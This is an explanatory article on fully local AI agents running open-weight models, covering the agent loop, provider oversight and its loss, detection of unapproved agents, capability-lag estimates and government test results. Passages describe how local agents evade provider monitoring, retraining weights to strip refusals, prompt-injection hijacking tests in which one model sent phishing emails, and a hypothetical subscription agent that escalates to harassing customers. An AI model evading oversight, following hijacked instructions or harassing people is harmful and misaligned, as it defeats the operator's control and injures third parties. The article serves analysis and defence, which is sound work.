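# Fully local AI agents built on open-weight models

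## What a fully local agent is and which controls it lacks

A fully local AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer under the direction of a language model running on hardware that the agent's operator controls. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. More commonly, an agent sends text over the internet to a model on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude. That company can record the text, refuse to answer it, or close the account that sent it. A fully local agent has no such company between the operator and the model.

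Fully local agents exist because some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, while users can reach a closed model only through an interface its developer controls. Some companies make both. OpenAI, for example, keeps the weights of its flagship models private but has released those of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a permissive licence.

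### Weights, runner, scaffold and tools

Model weights need a runner, a program that loads them into memory, takes in text and produces the model's reply. Common runners are llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM, all of which OpenAI's help page for gpt-oss lists as compatible. With weights and a runner, the operator has a chatbot. To turn it into an agent, the operator adds a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, a memory of what has happened so far, and a loop. The tools are ordinary functions that run a command, read or change a file, or open a web page.

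*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how employers can find unapproved agents on company laptops, defines an agent as software that uses a language model (remote or local), runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A script of a few dozen lines can meet this definition just as a commercial product does.

The word "local" causes some confusion because it can describe an agent whose model runs elsewhere. OpenAI calls Codex CLI, its command-line coding agent, a local software agent, although usually only the scaffold runs on the user's machine. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement hybrid execution, gives Anthropic's Claude Code as an example, and reserves "fully local" for agents that need no outside model. Moving from hybrid to fully local can be a small technical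 step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that users can change the address to which Codex CLI sends its requests, and Canale and Soulis note that most agents allow the switch through a single setting. Both kinds of agent can therefore use the same scaffold and tools, and differ only in where they send the text.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a programmer's small calendar program fails a test because a function returns 28 days for February 2028 instead of 29. She asks her agent to fix the program. Bolin's description of Codex CLI is detailed enough to follow what happens next.

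The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of each tool and how to call it, the permissions that apply, the path of the agent's working folder, and finally the programmer's request. If the model is hosted, the provider (the organisation that serves the model to users) receives all of this, linked to an account and a time. The folder's path often includes the user's name.

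The model then produces a tool call, which is structured text that names the command-line tool and the command to run the tests. Nothing has happened to the calendar program yet. If a provider hosted the model, it would have this text too, because its servers would have generated it.

Next, the scaffold executes the command on the programmer's machine, and the provider does not see this step. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider records the input, output, time, session and account for each call. The provider does not see the machine on which the agent runs, the tools running there, or what the agent does to the outside world.

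But the provider soon receives the result, because the scaffold adds the test's output, including the failed comparison and the line number, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model then makes a tool call to read the file, and the scaffold includes the contents in the next request. The model generates a correction, and the scaffold writes it to disk, reruns the tests and sends back the passing result. Codex CLI sends the whole history with every request, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before. A long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and when the history approaches the model's context limit, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

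So a provider can read text about an agent's work but does not observe the work directly. An operator can't easily withhold that text, because a model can't respond to, for example, a test failure it never receives. Chocron and colleagues base a tracing method on this fact. Someone being harmed by an unknown agent has an authorised body place a distinctive string, such as an odd reference code in a support message, where the agent will read it. The provider then searches a narrow window of its logs for the string to find the account. The method covers closed models and open-weight models at commercial hosts, but not models run on the operator's own infrastructure, where there is no provider with logs to search.

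When the programmer's agent is fully local, the scaffold sends the same text to a runner on the same computer. Ollama, for example, accepts connections only from the computer it runs on by default. The history of the repair is in that computer's memory and any logs she chooses to keep.

### What a provider can do

Provider visibility is a provider's ability to see how its model is used and to act on what it sees. Providers act on the basis of a usage policy. Anthropic's policy has prohibitions that apply to everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for particular settings, including agents. A policy alone doesn't prevent violations, so providers also need ways to detect them.

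Logs let a provider's staff reconstruct what an account did, but providers do not always keep them. OpenAI offers some customers "zero data retention", which means it does not store their data, and Bolin explains that Codex CLI sends self-contained requests partly to support these customers. Classifiers, which are models that check ongoing conversations for particular kinds of violation, do not depend on long-term storage in the same way. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several at once, each looking for a different harm, alongside human review.

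A provider that suspects misuse can warn the user, lower the rate at which the account may send requests, switch off a single tool, or suspend or close the account. Rate limits also restrict high-volume uses such as spam when the provider suspects nothing. Providers routinely close accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic reports 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025. This isn't good evidence that misuse rose sixteenfold, because one person can open many accounts and the stated grounds for action differ between the two years. The 2026 page includes breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries, while the 2025 page mentioned only the usage policy.

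Finally, a provider can change or withdraw the model. If someone finds a way around a safeguard, the developer of a closed model can fix the safeguard for every user at once. Providers withdraw models less often, but in June 2026 Anthropic halted access to a powerful model after the Trump administration declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and barred all users outside the United States from using them (Good Morning America, *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model*, 2026).

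Developers permanently give up most of these controls when they publish a model's weights. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* acknowledges that attackers could retrain the company's models to remove refusals, and that OpenAI could neither add new protections nor revoke access.

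Some controls remain after a model is downloaded. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will still tend to refuse them on a private machine, although AISI warns that people with access to the weights can often reverse such training easily. The developer's usage policy also still nominally applies. OpenAI has one for gpt-oss, along with a form for reporting violations, but it receives no data from self-hosted copies and would have to rely on others to report misuse. Operators can also rebuild some protections themselves. For example, OpenAI has published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that check text against a written policy on the operator's own hardware. These can help an operator catch a faulty agent, but they don't prevent deliberate misuse by the operator.

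### Four arrangements

An agent built on an open-weight model can still depend on a provider. Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them, and for an agent's operator this feels much like using a closed model. An operator can also rent a server from a cloud company and install a runner on it. The table compares these two options with the two extremes.

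| Arrangement | Who receives the prompts and outputs | What others can see | Who can stop the agent, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an interface | The provider, usually the model's developer | Network defenders can see connections to the provider's address | The provider can throttle or ban the account, change the model or withdraw it |
| Open weights at a third-party host | The host | Network defenders can see connections to the host; the model's developer sees nothing | The host can throttle or ban the account; the developer cannot intervene |
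| Open weights on a rented server | The operator | The cloud company has billing records and can observe computing load and network traffic | The cloud company can disable the server, revoke credentials or restrict its network |
| Open weights on owned hardware | The operator | An employer can inspect machines that it manages; websites and recipients see the agent's actions | The operator, or an employer on its own machines; outsiders can only block particular actions |

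A ban by a third-party host is weaker than a ban by the developer of a closed model, because the banned operator can use the same weights at another host or download them. On a rented server, the cloud company isn't involved in the exchange between scaffold and model, but it still owns the machine and can shut it down. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, contrasts this with home networks, where there is often no way to disable a machine from outside. Strictly speaking, only the last row describes a fully local agent.

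### A local model can still act online

A model running offline can generate text without a network, but the agent's tools may still use one. An agent on a home computer can visit websites, send email and publish code, and each of these actions reaches a system that belongs to someone else.

Outsiders have trouble recognising a fully local agent's activity. A software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that an agent on a consumer device leaves the same traces as a human user of that device, since both use the same browser and connection. Hybrid agents send a steady flow of requests to the addresses of known model providers, and another interviewee called watching this traffic the most reliable detection strategy available today. Fully local agents produce no such traffic. The paper lists only two kinds of outside trace for them, flaws that an agent introduces into public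 code and accidental data leaks, and cautions that even this list overstates what an observer can expect to find. Reports from people who dealt with an agent may be the only external record of what it did.

Employers are better placed to detect local agents because they can inspect the machine as well as the network. Canale and Soulis find that runners such as Ollama leave evidence in all six places they consider, including installed files, running processes, settings and the record of past programs. Their own detector scans Windows laptops every hour and tells the user when it finds an agent, but doesn't block anything. In tests with 12 synthetic agents on one workstation, it detected each agent in most runs, but a single scan caught an agent that ran intermittently only about one time in three. Canale and Soulis say the test is too small to rank detectors. This kind of detection also requires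 an employer who administers the computer, and a private person at home has no equivalent.

Network defenders can sometimes see a local model runner because it was accidentally exposed to the internet. Changing a single setting makes Ollama answer requests from anywhere on the internet, and SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found about 175,000 machines set up this way. Defenders can see the runner and the models it offers, but they often can't tell who is responsible for the machine.

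### Why people run agents locally

Most reasons for running an agent locally are mundane, such as privacy. A clinic or law firm may want an agent to work through files without sending them to another company. *AgentStop* (2026), a study of local agents on consumer devices, lists privacy, lower costs and independence from outside infrastructure as reasons.

Running an agent locally is less certain to save money than to protect privacy. AISI points out that the operator of a downloaded model pays only for computing, but someone still has to buy and maintain the machine. OpenAI says on its help page that self-hosting may be cheaper in some cases, but that its paid service may be more efficient once hosting, maintenance and upgrades are counted. That is reasonable, though OpenAI has an interest in saying so. Agents also use far more computation than chatbots, because one task can require a long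 chain of model calls, and *AgentStop* finds that measurements of single replies understate the burden on a personal device. AISI found open-weight models much cheaper in its tests. A long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But those figures are based on the developers' advertised prices for hosted access, so they do not show what a machine at home would cost.

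A provider also cannot change or retire a model that someone has downloaded. This helps companies that have tested their procedures on one version and researchers who want to repeat an experiment, but the downloaded copy does not receive fixes either. Users can also modify the model, and some safety research, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team, requires access to the weights.

Running an agent locally also makes its operator independent of what the model's developer does after release. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build an openly documented search agent, treats the ability to run AI without a provider's continued cooperation as one part of sovereignty, and the events of June 2026 gave users outside the United States an obvious reason to care about it. The same paper argues that weights alone do not deliver full independence. The operator still depends on what the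 developer did before release. Developers often keep their training data and methods to themselves, and a model may reflect its developer's choices, as when a Chinese model denies the 1989 massacre at Tiananmen Square. Retraining can correct the behaviours that someone thinks to test, but it does not show that no hidden ones remain.

### Misuse, misaligned agents and the lag

The consequences of losing provider visibility depend on whether the problem is misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm that the operator intends, as when a fraudster sets up an agent to run romance scams. A misaligned agent pursues something its operator did not intend. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent assigned to reduce cancellations at a subscription business, which finds that making customers feel guilty works and escalates to harassing them.

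They divide harm slightly differently, into intentional and unintentional. Unintentional harm includes configuration errors, such as a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. It also includes hijacking, in which instructions hidden on a web page redirect an agent from legitimate work. A hijacked agent fits the definition of a misaligned one because its operator did not want the result, although an outsider did.

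How much harm either kind of agent could do depends on its abilities. Some practitioners who spoke to Bollinger and colleagues were unimpressed, and one described models on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 as "really not that smart". A more exact measure is the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cybersecurity tasks as closed models from February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before a capability becomes available without a provider's controls. This preparation time is called the safety buffer.

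The other measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

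## How many months open models lag on capability indices and time horizons

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two to ten months. Much of this spread comes from which tests analysts use and how they convert score gaps into months.

### From a score gap to a lag

Analysts can convert scores to months by counting the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score, or by dividing today's gap in points by the rate at which the best closed models have been gaining points.

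Both methods give the same lag for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index and GPT-5 scores 150. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had scored slightly lower in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed K3's score on 5 March with 158.6. Counting from that date, K3 was 4.4 months behind.

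The top score on the day K3 appeared was 162.5, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so K3 trailed by just over five points. Epoch finds that the highest score any model has reached has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, that gap also equals about 4.4 months of progress.

The methods don't usually agree this well, because the frontier and the best open-weight score both move in jumps. The day before K3 appeared, the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 152.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025. The lag was therefore nearly eight months on 15 July, and K3 cut it to 4.4 months the next day. Any estimate for a single day depends heavily on how recently a good open model came out, which is why Epoch averages over many days.

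### Epoch's four months and eight points

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index, since January 2023. In a newer analysis covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

Those last two figures seem to conflict. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take nearly seven months to gain 8 points, not four.

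Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch bootstraps them, recalculating the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if the closed model scores higher in 90% of them. When Epoch requires the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

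That leaves just under a month unexplained, which isn't surprising because the 14-point rate is a two-year average and the frontier moves in jumps. The 5% rule can be generous. Under it, Kimi K3 would almost certainly count as having caught up with GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores only about one point more, because their uncertainty ranges overlap for most of their width. K3's lag would then start no earlier than 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead, and would fall from 4.4 months to less than three.

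Six months is the better estimate of how long ago closed models were about as good as today's open ones. The four-month figure is looser because it measures only how long the best closed model has been clearly better. The choice between these measures changes the estimated lag by more than its apparent growth from three months to four, so Epoch's two estimates are only weak evidence that open models have been falling further behind.

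### A second index tells a different story

Many commentators use another composite score, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, converts Intelligence Index scores into lags in months by matching each leading open model to the earliest closed model at the same level. The table compares some of those results with lags calculated from Epoch's central scores, measured from the release of the first closed model with a higher score.

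| Open-weight model | Release | First closed model above it on Epoch's index | Lag on Epoch's index | Lag on Artificial Analysis' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | 3.4 months | 9.8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months | 2.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |

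The indices differ by as much as six months on individual models, and they also differ on the trend. On Artificial Analysis' index, open models' lag shrank from almost ten months to between two and three and a half. On Epoch's, these three models became less competitive. The indices contain different tests, and near the frontier a difference of a point or two can match an open model to a closed one released several months earlier or later.

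The gap on Artificial Analysis' index also widened when its tests changed. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* put the best open-weight models at 54 and the leader, GPT-5.5, at 60. In July, Kimi K3 cut that gap to three points, scoring 57 against Claude Fable 5's 60, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Artificial Analysis then moved to a new version of the index with different tests. K3 scored 44 on it, nine points behind the new leader, Claude Fable 5.1, at 53.

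Tom's Hardware warns that the old and new scores are not comparable, and Anthropic had also released a better model in the meantime, so we can't conclude that the gap tripled. A gap in points has a fixed meaning only within one version of one index.

### Open models do worse on tests their developers haven't seen

Developers can study the questions in a public benchmark and train their models on similar ones. They can also include the questions themselves in the training data, deliberately or by accident. This is harder with a private benchmark, whose questions are not published. If open-weight models do relatively well only on public benchmarks, their scores there overstate how well they will handle unfamiliar work.

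An analysis from the spring of 2026 compared the lag on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each counted as a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 such measurements gave a lag of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. In both groups the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

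This method measures the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. It leaves out thresholds that no open model has yet crossed, and it can't show how long open models will take to reach today's best closed models.

The obvious explanation for the difference is that open-model developers optimise more for known tests, which Epoch AI also considers plausible. But the private benchmarks also cover different subjects from the public ones (all three "reasoning" benchmarks were private), so some of the difference may reflect subject matter instead of prior exposure to the tests. Testers also often run open models through third-party hosts to keep their questions confidential, and bugs at those hosts can slightly lower the scores. Some closed developers may also have had an unfair advantage on the private benchmarks, since OpenAI had access to part of the mathematics benchmark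 FrontierMath. All of these factors would make the private lag look longer than it is. They probably explain part of the difference, but it would be surprising if they explained a near doubling.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to be seen as right behind the frontier. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting, and he calls the models genuinely strong. In use, he finds that open models handle long contexts less well, which matters particularly for agents. He has to reset an agent's context more often with them than with Claude or Codex.

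GLM-5.2's measured lag depends heavily on the test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark of command-line work, the testing company vals.ai ran every model in the same scaffold and found GLM-5.2 within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months older. On Epoch's broader index, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes a similar pattern for Kimi K3, which scored close to the frontier on popular benchmarks but was much further behind in mathematics and cybersecurity.

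No developer has trained on an operator's own files and procedures, so they resemble a private test. The longer estimate of the lag is therefore probably the safer guide to how an open-weight model will compare on such work. The shorter estimate may be more accurate for routine coding, which developers everywhere train on heavily.

### Do the time horizons cross?

Time horizons avoid the problem of arbitrary points because they are measured in task length. The nonprofit research group METR publishes the best-known measurements. Mozilla fitted trend lines to them in a report on open-source AI published on 15 September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla found that closed models can now do tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. Mozilla also estimates that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months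 for closed models.

If open models are behind but improving faster, they must eventually catch up. The date is easiest to calculate in doublings. Open models gain 0.256 doublings a month (1/3.9) and closed models gain 0.182 (1/5.5), so the gap shrinks by about 0.075 doublings a month.

The size of the gap today depends on what "4.4 months behind" means:

- It may mean that open models match the closed models of 4.4 months ago. The gap is then the progress that closed models made in that time, which is 4.4/5.5, or 0.80 doublings. Dividing by 0.075 gives a crossing after about 11 months.
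- It may mean that open models will need another 4.4 months to reach today's closed level. The gap is then the progress that open models will make in that time, which is 4.4/3.9, or 1.13 doublings. The crossing comes after about 15 months.

Mozilla's data end on 1 September 2026, so the lines would cross in about late July or early December 2027.

An analyst might reasonably avoid planning around either date, because the crossing depends heavily on the assumed doubling times. If Mozilla is right about open models but closed models double every four months instead of every 5.5, the crossing moves from next year to more than 14 years away. If closed models double every 3.9 months or faster, it never happens. If the error is instead on the open side, and open models double every 4.5 months, the wait grows to about 20 or 24 months.

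The forecast also extends both lines far beyond the current data. If closed models have a time horizon of ten hours now, it would be about 39 hours at the earlier crossing and 67 hours at the later one. Tasks of that length would take a skilled person between one and nearly two working weeks, and they are several times longer than anything Mozilla credits to today's models.

Extended backwards, the same lines imply that open models were about nine months behind in September 2025 and have been gaining ever since. METR's measurement of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, fits this well. METR put the model's time horizon at just under an hour, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February of that year, a lag of more than eight months. But Mozilla may have used this measurement to draw the line, so it can't count as independent support. Epoch's index shows no such narrowing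 over the period, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks found the lag growing.

Mozilla also advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy. That doesn't make the fit wrong, and the caption on Mozilla's own chart is more cautious than the extrapolation: "the gap resets every release cycle." A smooth trend line also can't show whether open models will overtake closed ones or only catch up. If open developers progress partly by learning from closed models, they could stay close behind for years without passing them.

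### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed models of November 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, through its paid interface on 23 October 2026 and published the promised weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (the second, from a Chinese technology site, gives the date as 5 November, local time). Anyone can now download, modify and redistribute the model, although companies that earn more than $20 million a year and sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Nobody outside Moonshot could run K3.1 Pro locally during the 12 days between its launch and the release of the weights, so a lag measured from the launch is slightly too short for fully local agents. Few people can run it even now, because the compressed weights alone are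 about 1.4 terabytes.

In Moonshot's own results, the model is very close to the frontier on some tests and far behind on others. The table shows a selection of these scores, in percentages, as reported by IT之家.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| SWE Marathon v1.1 (coding) | 51.7 | 42.5 | 46.3 |
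| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks with many steps) | 43.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Program Bench (coding) | 31.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| HLE-Diamond (knowledge and reasoning) | 39.4 | 65.8 | 60.9 |

The lag differs between the two halves of the table. On the first three rows, an open-weight model matched or beat GPT-6 Astra, a closed model from September, which suggests a lag of two months or less. On the last three, it trailed the better closed model by 26 to 34 points.

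K3.1 Pro looks weaker on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on people's real work with agents, than on Moonshot's coding scores. Agent Arena uses signs of success or failure in users' sessions rather than votes. These signs include a user confirming that a task is finished, complaining or correcting the agent, or a command failing. From them, it estimates how much each model improves on the average one. Based on more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, behind twelve closed models. It was 5.1% better than average, up from 0.9% for K3.

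Closed developers released new models within days, either in response or because the releases were ready anyway. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Alibaba, a Chinese company that has published the weights of many earlier models, kept its new Qwen4-Max closed, so comparing Chinese and American models is not quite the same as comparing open and closed ones.

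It is hard to say how far these releases reopened the gap. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place on Artificial Analysis' index with a score of 65. Kimi K3 scored 44, but the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the index.

FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2. Adding 5.2 points to Moonshot's figure for GPT-6 Astra would give GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 47.0, nearly four points above K3.1 Pro, less than two weeks after K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Fable 5.2 would be slightly below K3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Moonshot each chose their own test conditions, so a difference of a few points between their figures may mean very little.

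### Closed models that the public can't use

All of these lags are measured from the date a closed model became available, or at least from a model with published scores. Epoch AI points out that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, competition or cost. Its index also cannot score a model without enough public benchmark results. For example, Epoch's data lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as an unreleased system without a score.

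Leaving out models that developers have not yet released makes the lag look too short. If a developer had a model working internally three months before releasing it, an open model that matched it four months after release would be seven months behind. The correction would differ from model to model, and outsiders rarely know when a developer first had a working version.

OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. A general index that omits this model may still measure general ability fairly well, but it may miss a great deal about cybersecurity. Anthropic likewise limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations, but TecAdmin explains that it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Public tests of Fable 5.2 therefore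 show most of what Mythos 5.2 can do in other fields.

Open-model developers also have unreleased models, so a comparison that included every lab's unreleased models might show a smaller gap than this suggests. But an operator running an agent locally can't use unpublished weights, whereas a closed developer can use its own unreleased models immediately.

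## Controlled tests of downloaded models on agent tasks

An index score may combine results from organisations that used different scaffolds and limits. In a controlled test, one organisation gives several models the same tasks, tools and budget, so a difference in scores is more likely to reflect the models. The most detailed controlled tests of open-weight agents come from two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. They mostly put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, but the gap tends to be larger when the task is long or new to the model.

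### GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026 much as the operator of a fully local agent would use it. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without going through Z.ai or any commercial host. The servers had expensive data-centre chips, though, so the results don't show how the model would perform on a home computer.

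CAISI used a quantized version of the model, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 and needs about half the memory. Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its own customers. To check that neither quantization nor a setup mistake was lowering the scores, CAISI reran two benchmarks and reproduced Z.ai's published results.

The closed models ran without their providers' external safeguards, so that refusals would not hide their abilities. Most of the agent tests used one simple scaffold and gave every model the same limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The table shows some of the scores as percentages with standard errors.

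| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Answer multiple-choice science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | Fix reported problems in real software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
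| CTF-Archive Diamond (public) | Solve difficult security puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| ExploitBench (public) | Develop exploits for known browser flaws | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |

On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are half a point apart, well within the margin of error. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind Opus 4.8, about three times the combined standard error, and 36 points behind GPT-5.5. Someone who chose a model for a local agent by its GPQA score would get a much weaker agent than they expected.

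GPQA Diamond is public and needs only an answer, while PortBench is private and needs a long series of actions. SWE-bench Verified helps separate these two factors because it is public but requires an agent to act. GLM-5.2 scores 12 points below Opus 4.8 on it and 6 below GPT-5.5. So a gap exists even on public agent tasks, and the larger gap on PortBench fits the pattern of open models doing worse on tests their developers haven't seen. Some of the contrast between GPQA Diamond and PortBench may arise only because the models all score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for them to differ.

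Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but the model scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI converts its results into a time lag using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of success, so it would complete the same task about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

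CAISI had found the same contrast between questions and tasks when it tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that the DeepSeek models nearly matched American models on science questions, but the best American model solved 20% to 80% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks.

### Resistance to hijacking

CAISI also tested how well GLM-5.2 resists hijacking in a simulated office, where agents worked with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained hostile instructions. It selected the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

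This is a large improvement on the open-weight models of 2025. In tests that year, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. Another DeepSeek model, V3.1, sent phishing emails for the attacker in 48% of cases, compared with none for GPT-5.

CAISI also used an automated system that kept adapting its attacks to each model, because a model with a perfect score against known attacks may still fail against new ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions, so it is weak evidence for ranking the models.

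In the hijacking tests, CAISI left the providers' external safeguards on for the closed models and tested GLM-5.2 without any, because operators would normally use the models that way. Some of the closed models' advantage may therefore come from those safeguards.

### Short tasks and a 32-step network

AISI's study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compared short tasks with long ones. The short tasks were 70 exercises in particular cybersecurity skills, and each model had five attempts at each. The four-month lag AISI found for GLM-5.2 comes from these tasks, on which the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a lag of five months. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests during 2025.

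The long task was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 sequential steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, so its lag was longer on this task, at almost seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cybersecurity even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this task, compared with five on the short tasks.

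GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't say why. The model may not have known how to do the next step, or it may have known how but lost track of its plan after working for so long. Starting a fresh agent at step 12 would help to distinguish these explanations. The difference matters because a better scaffold might help an agent that loses track, whereas an agent that lacks a skill probably needs a better model.

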